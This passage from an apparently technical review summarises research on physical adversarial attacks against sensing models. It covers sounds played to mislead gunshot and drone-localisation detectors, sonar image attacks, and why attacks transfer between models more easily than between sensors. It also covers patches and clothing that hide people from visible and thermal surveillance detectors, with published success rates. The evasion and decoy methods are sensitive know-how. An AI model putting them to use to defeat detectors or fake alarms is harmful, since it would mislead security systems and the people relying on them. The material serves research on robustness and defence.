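Someone who plays a computed sound through a loudspeaker cannot choose the numbers that the detector receives. The microphone records the sound once along the direct path and again after each reflection:

recorded(t) = a₁ × s(t − d₁/c) + a₂ × s(t − d₂/c) + … + noise

Here s is the sound that leaves the loudspeaker, c is the speed of sound, and each path has a length d and strength a. If a reflection off a wall travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound, it arrives 10 milliseconds later and overlaps with later sound from the loudspeaker. The loudspeaker and microphone also weaken some frequencies and add noise.

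Timing is also a problem for the attacker. Su and colleagues compute changes that fit one recording, sample by sample. At 16,000 samples per second, moving the loudspeaker a metre closer makes the added sound arrive 47 samples earlier relative to the sound it is supposed to hide. An attacker who wants to hide breaking glass also has to start the loudspeaker at exactly the right moment, without knowing precisely how the glass will sound.

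Attackers can prepare for such variation with expectation over transformation, the method that keeps printed patterns effective from several angles. They simulate many rooms, positions and starting times, and look for a sound that works on average:

minimise over δ: E[ error( r₁ ∗ x + r₂ ∗ δ + noise ) ]

The symbol ∗ means applying a room's set of echoes to a sound, where r₁ is the set for the path from the real source and r₂ is the set for the path from the loudspeaker. The error is lowest when the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

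The physical tests of this idea come from speech recognition. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, accounted for echoes and noise when computing their sounds. As far as they knew, they were the first to mislead a complex speech recogniser by playing such sounds through the air. They also note that one outdoor loudspeaker or radio broadcast could reach many devices at once, whereas a printed pattern has to be in front of each camera. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) used randomly chosen room echoes and included tests through the air. It also cites earlier success at distances of up to 6 metres, even without a clear line between loudspeaker and microphone.

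These results make a physical attack on a sound-event detector plausible indoors. They are weaker evidence that an attack would work on a gunshot detector on a street, where distances are longer and wind and traffic change the background. They also predate 2025 and concern speech models.

### The right sound in the wrong place

Creating a phantom is much easier than hiding a real sound. An attacker can simply play a recording of a gunshot, which is an ordinary decoy and needs no computed change. If the recording and the loudspeaker are good enough, a classifier that receives the sound from one microphone has little to distinguish it from a real shot. Several microphones at known positions provide a further check, because the sound reaches them at different times:

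time difference = (distance to B − distance to A) / speed of sound

Suppose microphones A and B stand 200 metres apart, and the attacker wants a gunshot to appear at a point between them, 50 metres from A and 150 metres from B. The attacker's loudspeaker is also on the line between the microphones, but 120 metres from A and 80 metres from B. With sound travelling at 340 metres per second, the arrival times in thousandths of a second are:

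| Source | Reaches A | Reaches B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shot at the intended point | 147 | 441 | +294 |
| Copy from the loudspeaker | 353 | 235 | −118 |
| Same copy, played 100 later | 453 | 335 | −118 |

A recording of a gunshot can match the original perfectly and still reach microphone B before microphone A, when a shot from the intended point would reach A first. Delaying the playback doesn't help, because it shifts both arrivals equally. Ordinary measurement errors are too small to explain the mismatch. For example, a system that assumed a temperature 10°C too low would misestimate the speed of sound by about 6 metres per second, which would change the expected difference in arrival times by only about 5 thousandths of a second.

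Two microphones are not always enough to verify a sound's position from the difference in its arrival times. Every position along a certain curve gives the same difference, so a loudspeaker anywhere on that curve would pass the check. A third microphone, placed off the line through the first two, usually narrows the possible positions to one or two points. An attacker could try to place a loudspeaker near each microphone and time them to imitate the intended arrivals, but each microphone would also pick up the other loudspeakers, and these extra sounds might reveal the attack.

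A more basic limit is that the check detects only false locations, not false gunshots. If the attacker doesn't care where the phantom shot appears, the system will correctly locate the loudspeaker and report a shot there. The location then helps expose the fake only if it is implausible, such as inside a sealed building, or if a camera can check it.

### A loudspeaker against a drone's microphones

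Published attacks on detectors that listen for drones are hard to find. *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization* (Shor, Baskin and Bronstein, 2025) describes the closest experiment, which studied a drone that uses sound to work out its own position. A ring of microphones on the drone records the noise of its rotors, including echoes from the walls, and a neural network estimates the drone's position from these recordings.

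The attacker places one loudspeaker in the room and doesn't know where the drone will be, so Shor and colleagues used full access to the network to compute a single sound meant to work everywhere. They built it from pure tones that repeat in step with the rotors, to make it harder to notice. The sound could be up to about half as loud as the drone. They calculated what the microphones would record using models of how sound travels through several rooms, and did not play the sound to a flying drone.

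The average error rose from 4.87 percent of the room's size to as much as 37.4 percent. If this figure represents a distance in a square room, the network did about as badly as always guessing the centre, which would give an error of 38 percent. The simulation included no sound apart from the drone and the loudspeaker, so the attack caused the whole increase. In a separate test with the strongest white noise tried, the error was 14.7 percent without an attack and 35 percent with the loudest attack.

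Optimizing the loudspeaker's position brought almost no improvement over placing it in the centre of the room. Shor and colleagues call this notable because an attacker could skip a demanding calculation. But the search moved the loudspeaker only slightly from the centre, so the comparison provides little evidence about loudspeakers in a corner or behind furniture.

The ring of microphones did not protect the drone because the network had no step for rejecting sound from elsewhere. Shor and colleagues' defence adds one. The drone shifts the timing of its rotors by a known amount j, which delays its own noise by j but leaves the loudspeaker's sound unchanged. The rotor noise at time j is then the same as it was at time 0 without the shift, and subtracting the two recordings cancels it:

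recording at time j with shift j − recording at time 0 without a shift = p(j) − p(0)

where p is the attacker's sound at the microphone. Repeating this for every j recovers the whole of the attacker's sound except for one constant, which they set to zero. The drone can then subtract the result from its recording. This reduced the error to below 6 percent.

The method takes several seconds to recover one cycle of the attacker's sound. During that time the sound must repeat unchanged, and presumably the drone must stay almost still, since the echoes change when it moves. A sound that varies unpredictably would break the calculation, although the tested attack also depends on a regular rhythm. The model also assumes all the rotors turn at the same constant speed. In real flight they speed up and slow down to keep the drone stable, which could interfere with both the attack and the defence.

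### Computed changes to sonar data

In a 2024 review of research on the robustness of learned sonar systems, Aubard and colleagues listed only four papers under adversarial attacks. One of these, *Training with Noise Adversarial Network*, uses a second network to add sonar-like noise during training so that the detector copes better with new images, and doesn't study an attacker. Another, Aubard and colleagues' own ROSAR, computes changes that resemble missing lines in a side-scan image and retrains the detector on them, which improved its robustness by up to 1.85 percent.

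The strongest published attack on side-scan images uses the Lambertian model of reflection, which describes how a rough surface scatters sound. In its simplest form,

echo strength = incoming sound × reflectivity × cos(angle)

where the angle is measured from the direction that the surface faces. A slope facing the sonar looks bright, and one that the sound only grazes looks dark. *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (2023) tested the attack on a dataset with three categories. A single step of the calculation reduced the accuracy of a well-trained classifier to 7.31 percent, and repeated steps reduced it to zero. Random guessing among three equally common categories would achieve 33 percent, so the attack did more than obscure the image. It pushed the classifier towards wrong answers. When the attacker wanted a particular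 wrong label, 97 percent of the attempts succeeded.

These results come from altered images. To produce such changes under water, someone would have to reshape the seabed, cover it with a different material or send false echoes into the sonar. How each of these looked would depend on the sonar's height and direction. Placing reflectors for synthetic aperture radar poses a similar difficulty, but the radar studies at least simulated objects that someone could put on the ground.

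Aubard and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Feng and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent to alter spectrograms of ship noise and attack both convolutional networks and transformers. Changing a spectrogram is even further from a physical attack than changing a recording. Neighbouring frames share half or more of their audio samples, so an altered spectrogram may not correspond to any sound a loudspeaker could produce.

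Sonar models can also fail badly with no attacker present. Aubard and colleagues describe a pipeline detector whose average precision was 98 percent on its training data but 15 percent on images recorded on another date and at a different height above the seabed. In another case, wind and waves lifted a sonar out of the water, leaving black lines in the image, and the detector missed a wall. A test of a physical decoy would need to compare its success with failures like these. Otherwise, researchers might attribute errors to the decoy that a change in height would have caused anyway.

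Defences that work for images are difficult to apply to underwater sound. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* points out that adversarial training needs realistic examples of attacks, which are hard to generate for underwater sound. Certified defences, which prove that no change below a certain size can alter the label, assume a limit on how much the input can change, but sound travelling through water doesn't stay within such a limit. A small movement of the source or a layer of warmer water can change the whole recording, even when the source emits exactly the same sound.

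## Why an attack carries over to another model more easily than to another sensor

If two models use colour images, an altered object changes their input in the same way, and an attack transfers if both respond alike. A model that uses another type of sensor receives different data, in which the alteration may not appear at all.

### Aligned gradients

An attacker who cannot inspect the target often computes the attack on a substitute model. The substitute's error on an image rises fastest in the direction of its gradient g_S, so the attacker changes the image by a small step of length ε in that direction. According to a derivation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), the target's error then rises by about

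rise in error = ε × |g_T| × cos(angle between g_S and g_T)

where g_T is the target's own gradient and |g_T| its length. With full access to the target, the attacker could use g_T itself, and the cosine would be 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. The length |g_T| matters too, because a model whose error barely reacts to small changes is hard to mislead with any substitute.

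An attack can transfer even when the cosine between the two models' gradients is small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in size. Suppose the gradients have a cosine of 0.1, roughly 40 times as large. If a white-box attack on the target model needs a twentieth of the permitted change, the transferred attack needs ten times as much, which is half the permitted change, so it still succeeds. This estimate assumes that the error rises linearly with the change, so it becomes less accurate as the change grows.

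### Patterns that models share and people overlook

The best-known explanation for this alignment is that models trained on similar data learn to rely on the same patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describe a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image. With two possible labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they compare

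usefulness = E[ y × f(x) ]

usefulness under attack = E[ minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ) ]

A non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images but stops helping when an attacker can make small changes to them. For example, the fine texture of cat photographs might differ slightly from that of dog photographs. A model gains accuracy by using this difference, and an attacker can reverse it without a person noticing. If two models both use the texture, the same change misleads both.

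Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with images that looked mislabelled. For example, they changed a picture of a dog just enough for an existing model to classify it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". A new model trained on these images achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the small changes must have contained real information about cats.

This shows that some adversarial inputs use real patterns in the data, but not that all do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample by Nakkiran. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call the exceptions "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular trained model. They trained four more copies of the attacked model, differing only in their random starting values, and measured how much each adversarial image changed the copies' output. When the attack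 could make only very small changes to an image, a sizable share of the successful images barely affected the copies. With larger changes, most successful images affected the copies too.

Crawford and colleagues partly assume what they want to explain, because they measure whether an attack exploits real patterns by whether it transfers to the copies. As a separate check, they deliberately computed images that would not transfer, then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. These changes restored the correct label in about 86 percent of cases, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label in 95 percent of cases under the same changes.

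FlyTrap's progressive umbrella patterns worked in print but transferred poorly to other trackers, so a pattern robust enough to work in print does not necessarily transfer.

Other critics question what the non-robust features are. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), they are useful mainly to models trained in the same way, so they are closer to shortcuts than to general properties of the images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of features that people also recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) summarises a geometric explanation. Some attacks end in a small pocket of wrong answers that exists in the substitute but not in the target, while attacks that end in a broad region of high error seem to transfer better. These explanations are compatible,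 since such a pocket would be an adversarial bug.

### How often attacks transfer between architectures

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 images and allowed each colour value to change by up to 16 steps out of 255. The table shows the success rates of five attacks computed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional, while ViT is a transformer.

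| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (a single gradient step) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM (ten smaller steps) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM (adds momentum) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| MEF (seeks broad regions of high error) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| OPS (adds random transformations and changes) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

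Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on the source model, ResNet-50, but reduced it on every other model, because the extra steps fitted the attack more closely to ResNet-50. The basic methods rarely misled the transformer, ViT. The true effect may be even smaller than 7.5 percent, because Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, including any that ViT would have produced without an attack.

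The last two rows show that weak transfer can be improved. OPS applies much the same idea as expectation over transformation, and it misled ViT in 90.6 percent of cases. But any wrong label counted as a success for these attacks. When OPS had to produce a particular label, its success rate on ViT fell to 13.0 percent, while L2T, the best comparable method, reached 41.5 percent. Wang and colleagues changed image files rather than physical objects, so these figures leave out the losses from printing and viewing angle.

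Such figures are hard to compare between papers because the definitions differ. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the fooling rate using only the inputs that misled the source model. If 500 of 1,000 images mislead the source and 200 of those 500 also mislead the target, the fooling rate is 40 percent. Wang and colleagues would divide by all 1,000 images.

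Transfer success also depends on direction. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports much lower success from Inception-v3 to a ViT than from the ViT to Inception-v3. Attacks can transfer well within a model family. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, they succeeded in 91.1 to 93.4 percent of cases between transformers and in 72 to 82.4 percent between convolutional networks. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), attacks built on adversarially trained models transfer better than those built on ordinary ones, even when the target has a different architecture. Publishing an adversarially trained model may therefore also help attackers.

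There is less evidence on detectors and physical patterns. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, found that changes computed on one detector transferred best to detectors with the same architecture. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches made for convolutional detectors also misled transformer classifiers. The study did not compare these patches with random ones, so some of the effect may come from covering part of the image.

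The form of the data can matter as much as the model's architecture. For example, Subramanian and colleagues' attacks on spectrogram models rarely transferred to their raw-audio model.

### The extra condition for another sensor

To compare different sensors, one has to start from the object instead of the image. Let u be a list of changes to an object, such as the amount of paint on each part of its surface. If the changes are small, the data from sensor B change by about J_B u, where J_B is a table that gives the effect of each change to the object on each value the sensor delivers. The score that B's model gives the object then changes by about

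change in B's score = g_B · (J_B u)

Here g_B is the gradient of the score, and the dot product multiplies each change in the data by its effect on the score and adds up the results. To hide the object, the attack must make this sum negative enough to bring the score below the detection threshold.

Suppose the attacker designed u only against sensor A. For a given size of change, the most effective choice is u = −η × J_Aᵀ g_A, where η sets the size and J_Aᵀ g_A is the gradient of A's score with respect to the object itself. Inserting this into the first formula gives

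change in B's score = −η × (J_Aᵀ g_A) · (J_Bᵀ g_B)

When both models use the same type of sensor from the same position, J_A and J_B are equal, and the attack transfers if the gradients g_A and g_B are similar enough. With different sensors, g_A and g_B are not directly comparable, since one may refer to pixels and the other to points in space. The attacker needs a change to the object that lowers both scores.

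An attack can fail to carry over to sensor B in two ways. B may not register the change, so J_B u is close to zero. A thermal camera, for example, barely registers a change of colour if the old and new paints have the same temperature and emit infrared equally well. Or B may register the change without its score falling. A metal sheet that covers a vehicle's familiar colours could make the vehicle harder to recognise in a photograph but strengthen its radar echo.

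The formulas are only approximations, and a printed pattern is not a small change. But if a sensor does not register a change, no model that uses its data can respond to that change, however large it is.

A change is more likely to transfer between sensors if several of them register it. A change in an object's shape, for example, can affect a colour image, a LiDAR point cloud and a radar echo at once. An ordinary decoy with the right shape might therefore mislead more than one sensor, even though it wasn't optimised against any model. This depends on how much each model relies on shape and how closely the decoy matches the other properties the sensors measure.

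### An invented example with print and film

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Someone covers a surface with two materials, and each part of the surface can have only one of them. Printed colour covers a share p, and a film that emits little infrared covers a share e, so p + e = 1. A detector for colour images and one for thermal images both start with a score of 0.90 and report the object if the score is at least 0.60. The materials change the scores as follows:

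visible score = 0.90 − 0.6 × (p + 0.1e)

thermal score = 0.90 − 0.64e

The film slightly disturbs the colour image, while the print has no effect on the thermal image.

| Print | Film | Visible score | Thermal score | Detectors that report the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.90 | Thermal |
| 70% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.71 | Thermal |
| 50% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.58 | Neither |
| 40% | 60% | 0.62 | 0.52 | Visible |
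| 0% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.26 | Visible |

Print alone is the most effective choice against the colour camera, but it does not transfer. Both detectors fail only if the film covers between about 47 and 56 percent of the surface. An attacker who optimised for one camera would have no reason to choose that mixture of print and film, so fooling both detectors with it would be a joint attack rather than transfer.

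The mixture also performs worse against each camera than the material designed for that camera. With equal shares, both scores are just below the threshold, and a small change in lighting or temperature could push either above it. If the threshold were 0.55 instead of 0.60, no mixture would hide the object from both detectors, because the visible detector would miss it only with less than 46 percent film and the thermal detector only with more than 55 percent.

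The conflict arises because area covered by one material is not available to the other. Real materials may not divide so neatly, and real scores rarely change linearly, so the example cannot be used to predict how often joint attacks succeed.

### Several kinds of data in one learned space

Some newer models seem to make the type of sensor matter less. ImageBind, for example, converts colour images, thermal images, sounds and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. It is trained to give related inputs similar embeddings, such as a picture of a dog and a recording of barking. Other programs can then use an embedding regardless of the kind of data it came from.

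Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They changed an image x slightly so that its embedding moved towards that of an unrelated text y:

maximise over δ: cos( E_image(x + δ), E_text(y) )

ImageBind uses encoders to convert images and text into vectors called embeddings. When Zhang and colleagues changed pixel values by up to 16 steps out of 255, ImageBind gave all 100 test images the label the attacker had chosen. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered images and the chosen labels reached 0.96, compared with 0.29 for images and their correct labels. Programs that used the altered embeddings to generate pictures or text often produced wrong results too, even though the changes had not been designed against those programs.

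The attack also worked on thermal images, where changes of 8 steps gave every image the wrong label. This test was easier because it had only two labels, "person" and "street", and ImageBind mislabeled 32 percent of the images without any attack. A change of one step raised the error rate by only 7 percentage points, to 39 percent.

Zhang and colleagues call their attacks "cross-modal" because the altered input and the attacker's target are different kinds of data. They altered colour images to mislead the image encoder and thermal images to mislead the thermal encoder, but did not test whether an object altered to mislead one encoder would also mislead the other. Although the encoders share an embedding space, a printed pattern that leaves the thermal image unchanged also leaves the thermal embedding unchanged. The distance between that embedding and the altered colour embedding might help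 reveal the attack.

Their transfer results also depend on how closely the models are related. ImageBind and AudioCLIP, another model of this type, both build on an image model called CLIP, but ImageBind uses a transformer version and AudioCLIP uses a convolutional one, ResNet-50.

| Attack computed on | Success on ImageBind | Success on AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a transformer | 100% | 1% |
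| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 0% | 88% |
| Both CLIP models together | 100% | 90% |

Attacks computed on one CLIP model transferred almost perfectly to the model derived from it and hardly at all to the model derived from the other CLIP model. Computing a single change against both CLIP models removed this difference. The AudioCLIP figures are for a partially trained version, which probably remained closer to CLIP. The attacks did not transfer to the fully trained version, so deriving two models from the same original was not enough for attacks to transfer after further training.

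ImageBind and AudioCLIP are no longer new, and defences have improved. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) reduced the attack's success on ImageBind to nearly zero by using generative models to reconstruct each input without the attacker's changes. An attacker who knows about such a defence may do better. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression cut the attack's success on ImageBind from 100 to 5 percent, but an attack that accounted for the compression succeeded 88 percent of the time.

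### Colour and depth, photographs and radar images

The word "depth" can also be misleading, because some networks estimate distances from a single colour image, without a second sensor. *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (Wong, Cicek and Soatto, 2020) shows that changing the image too slightly for people to notice can remove a car from such a network's depth map. A LiDAR pointed at the same car would still have received its echoes, because changing an image file does not affect laser light.

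Wong and colleagues also found that these changes did not transfer from one depth network to another, but changes computed for several networks at once caused errors in all of them. This resembles the result for CLIP, and in both cases all the attacked models took colour images as input. A direct test of transfer between colour and depth sensors would place the same altered object in front of a camera and a LiDAR and compare each model's output with its output for the unaltered object.

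An experimenter could copy a computed change between a photograph and a SAR image of the ground. This would show whether two models respond to similar pixel patterns, but not whether any object could produce the change in both images. Paint that alters a vehicle's colour may hardly affect its radar echo. The corner reflectors that Lemeire and colleagues placed in simulated SAR images would appear in a photograph as metal objects on or near the vehicle. They might confuse a model trained on photographs, but Lemeire and colleagues chose the reflectors' positions using only radar images. A convincing test would need photographs and SAR images of the same reflectors, and a control with the reflectors in random positions.

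### Energy that enters the wrong sensor

Sound can mislead a camera's model without misleading any model that takes sound as input. Poltergeist, an attack published in 2021, targets cameras with image stabilisation, which use motion sensors to detect shaking and then move the lens or adjust the image to compensate. Sound at a suitable frequency makes the tiny mechanical parts of a motion sensor vibrate, so it registers movement when the camera is still. The camera compensates for this false movement and blurs the picture, which can cause a detector to miss an object or mislabel it.

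PhantomLiDAR, published in 2024, attacks LiDAR with electromagnetic interference that induces false signals in the sensor's electronics, so the attacker does not have to send laser light into its receiver. The paper's subtitle uses the term "cross-modality signal injection" because energy of one kind disturbs a sensor designed to measure another. The attack still targets a single sensor, and it does not show whether an attack on LiDAR would also mislead a camera's model.

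Such interference could be part of a joint attack. In Khan and Hasan's *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), the attacker projects infrared light to create a false object for the camera and uses a laser or electromagnetic interference to create a matching one for the LiDAR. The attacker designs a separate signal for each sensor, so success would not be evidence of transfer either. Khan and Hasan simulated the attack's results by editing recorded data and did not build the attack.

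Poltergeist would show transfer between sensor types only if the same sound misled both the model that receives the blurred images and a model that uses microphone recordings.

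## Visible and thermal cameras as a measured test of transfer

Visible and thermal cameras are a good pair for testing transfer between sensor types because researchers can easily film a person in a patterned shirt with both at the same time. Most published experiments instead test patterns designed for the thermal camera alone or joint attacks designed for both.

### Ink and heat

Ink changes the light that a surface reflects, but a thermal camera mostly records radiation that the surface itself emits. If temperatures don't differ much, the temperature it shows is roughly

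apparent temperature = ε × surface temperature + (1 − ε) × temperature of the surroundings

where ε is the emissivity, the surface's radiation as a share of the most that any surface could emit at that temperature. Cloth has an emissivity of around 0.95, and most inks hardly change it. In a room at 20°C, a shirt at 30°C appears to be at 29.5°C. A metal film on the same shirt, with an emissivity of 0.1, appears to be at 21°C although it is just as warm, because it mainly reflects the room. An attacker can therefore change a thermal image by changing either the temperature or the emissivity, and ordinary ink usually changes neither.

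Thermal patterns also have to be coarser than printed ones because heat spreads sideways through cloth, blurring sharp edges, and thermal cameras have fewer pixels. The camera that Hu and colleagues used records 384 by 288 brightness values, about 110,000 per image, while a full HD colour image contains about 6.2 million values.

### A universal pattern for thermal cameras

Hu and colleagues designed their Universal Physical Patch Attack (UPPA) around these limits. The person wears a few cold patches with smoothly curved outlines, which appear as dark areas on a bright body. In digital tests on five thermal datasets and nine detectors, they computed a separate universal pattern for each combination of detector and dataset.

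The average success rate ranged from 52.59 percent on the hardest dataset to 77.90 percent on the easiest. Success varied more between detectors than between datasets. On the FLIR v1.3 dataset, the attack succeeded in 89.91 percent of cases against Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector, but in only 20.20 percent against DETR, a transformer.

The physical tests had an overall success rate of 92.59 percent, but they covered only YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres. The rate fell from 100 percent at 6 metres to 85.29 percent at 8.4 metres. In digital tests on FLIR v1.3, the success rate against the same detector was only 62.42 percent. Patterns normally become less effective once they are made and worn, so the physical tests were probably easier, perhaps because the person stood close to the camera.

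The precise design may matter less than the overall rates suggest. Digitally replacing the cold blocks with warm ones lowered the success rate only from 62.42 to 51.59 percent, and a search that tried random candidates and kept the best reached 55.41 percent. Neither test used an arbitrary pattern, which would be the proper control, but the results suggest that much of the effect comes from breaking up the body's outline.

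Hu and colleagues also tested whether patterns computed on one thermal detector misled others.

| Pattern computed on | Success on that model | Success on Faster R-CNN | Success on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 62.42% | 60.20% | 58.76% |
| DETR | 20.20% | 80.00% | 90.00% |

The pattern made for DETR rarely misled DETR but almost always misled Mask R-CNN, which seems odd. The researchers seem to have counted transfer only among images that had already misled the source model, although the paper does not say so. This would explain the percentages, since 20.20 percent matches 20 of 99 images, and 80 and 90 percent match 16 and 18 of those 20. Likewise, 62.42 percent matches 98 of 157 images, and 60.20 percent matches 59 of those 98. The DETR transfer figures would then rest on about 20 images.

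Hu and colleagues conclude that patterns transfer better from transformers to convolutional detectors than in the other direction. But the few images that mislead a robust model may be difficult images in which many detectors would miss the person. The weak transfer from YOLOv3 to DETR, 14.30 percent, is less open to this objection.

### One shape for two cameras

Colour and thermal cameras both show an object's outline if its material differs from the background in colour and temperature. Wei, Huang and colleagues used this to hide pedestrians with pieces of white insulating material (*Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, 2023). The pieces look white to a colour camera and cold to a thermal one, and the attacker optimises only their shape.

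A shape can work well against one detector and fail against the other. For each detector, the researchers therefore measured

progress = (score without patch − score with patch) / (score without patch − threshold)

which reaches 1 when the score falls to the detection threshold. They then searched for the shape with the highest minimum of the two values. Suppose one shape achieves 1.5 against the visible detector and 0.7 against the thermal one, and another achieves 1.05 against both. The first has the higher sum, but only the second hides the person from both cameras. In digital tests, using the minimum instead of the sum raised the success rate from 50.83 to 73.33 percent. Circles, squares, rectangles and triangles of the same size, in the same places, succeeded in at most 15 percent of cases, so the effect was not simply due to covering part of the person.

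These digital rates come from favourable conditions, because the researchers selected 120 images in which the detectors had recognised the person well and computed a new shape for each. In physical tests filmed indoors from the front at 4 metres, the patch hid a standing person from both detectors in 73.50 percent of frames. The rate fell to 46.50 percent at an angle of 30 degrees and 57 percent outdoors. An extended version, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), also optimised the patch's position, which raised the digital rate to 83.33 percent.

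Hu and Shi (2023), in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, object that a plain white patch is too weak in visible light. For their own patch, designed for vehicles, they first optimised the outline against the thermal detector and then optimised a colour pattern within it. In digital tests the patch misled both detectors in 98.17 percent of cases. A single-colour version reached 90 percent, so the pattern added only about 8 percentage points.

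Wei and colleagues' results don't support the objection either. Their white patch was less effective against the thermal detector, lowering its average precision by 74.31 percentage points, compared with 99.19 for the visible detector. Most scenes in their dataset were filmed at night, though, and a white patch might work less well by day or on a pale car.

### Clothing that changes when heated

Both studies from 2023 used flat patches on older detectors, but more recent work has moved to clothing. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a heater inside it. A dark coating then turns transparent and reveals a printed pattern, while the heated area forms a second pattern for the thermal camera. Like Hu and Shi, they first optimised the outline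 against a thermal detector and then the colours inside it.

The same area can serve both cameras here because the heat comes from beneath the print. The two parts share an outline but may not be equally strong. In digital tests, the visible pattern succeeded in 38.4 to 54.4 percent of cases on one dataset, depending on the detector, and the thermal pattern in 80.2 to 88.6 percent on another. These tests used different people and images, so they don't show how often both detectors would be misled at once.

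The abstract reports a success rate above 80 percent in physical tests, but the paper does not break this figure down by camera, distance or scene. In the paper's photographs of these tests, the shirt works at up to 30 metres and at angles of up to 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, the visible detector found the wearer again, but the thermal detector still did not. This is consistent with the fine printed colours blurring at a shorter distance than the coarse heat pattern.

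### Dividing a garment between print and film

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a shirt and trousers designed to work from every direction. Earlier researchers had laid transparent films over a printed pattern, but according to Zhu and colleagues these films block 30 percent of the light and weaken the print. Their clothing instead consists of small squares, each carrying either printed colour or metal film. More area for one pattern therefore leaves less for the other, as in the earlier invented example with print and film.

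For each square, the simulation calculates what the two cameras record:

appearance = p × (printed colour, body heat) + (1 − p) × (film colour, film heat)

where p is 1 for print and 0 for film. The attacker can adjust the printed colour gradually by following the gradient, but p has no values between 0 and 1 that anyone could manufacture. A simple way round this is to let p vary continuously during the optimisation and round it at the end. The trouble is that the printed colours then fit a garment with half-film squares that disappears when the program rounds p. This method succeeded in only about 66 percent of cases on average.

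Zhu and colleagues round p during optimisation. At each step, the program randomly selects about 70 percent of the squares, rounds their p to 0 or 1, and adjusts only their colours. In the remaining squares, it adjusts p and holds the colours fixed. Each square is therefore sometimes adjusted as finished print or film and sometimes free to switch between them. This adapts the colours to a garment that could exist, and average success rose to 99.6 percent. The straight-through estimator, a standard method for the same problem, averaged 93.2 percent.

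The 99.6 percent figure comes from a digital test, in which the researchers placed computer-generated people wearing the clothing into 500 pairs of visible and thermal images and varied their direction and distance. They also computed separate clothing for each kind of detector: early, middle and late fusion, and a pair of independent detectors, one for each camera.

### Filming the clothing, and the 2023 patch again

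For the physical test, Zhu and colleagues used a visible and a thermal camera to film five volunteers walking in groups, indoors and outdoors, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. They recorded 116 videos and took one pair of images per second, for a total of 5,220 pairs. Each video supplied about 45 pairs on average, and successive pairs resemble each other, so the test contains far fewer than 5,220 independent trials.

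Some volunteers wore ordinary clothes or held the patch by Wei and colleagues. The table shows how often each detector missed them.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | 2023 patch | Computed clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Middle fusion | 19.6% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Independent, visible | 9.4% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Independent, thermal | 11.6% | 22.2% | 64.4% |
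| Average | 14.2% | 27.5% | 71.0% |

The detectors already missed a fair number of people in ordinary clothes, so the computed clothing accounts for about 57 percentage points of the average. Clothing with a random arrangement of print and film averaged 14.2 percent, the same as ordinary clothes, which shows that the arrangement mattered and the materials alone had no measurable effect.

The table lists separate rates for the last two detectors, 61.2 and 64.4 percent, but does not show how often both missed the same person. That share could be anything from 25.6 to 61.2 percent. It is the relevant figure for a system that raises an alarm if either camera finds someone, and it may be well below the 71.0 percent average.

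The 2023 patch did much worse here than in its original tests, where it succeeded in 46.5 to 73.5 percent of frames. The main difference is probably the viewing angle. The original tests covered angles of up to 30 degrees to either side, which is a sixth of all directions, and a flat patch held in front of the body is invisible from behind. Suppose the patch still worked as well as it originally did within that sixth, about 64 percent on average, and had no effect elsewhere. With the cameras spread evenly around the person, the detectors would miss the person in about 22 percent of images:

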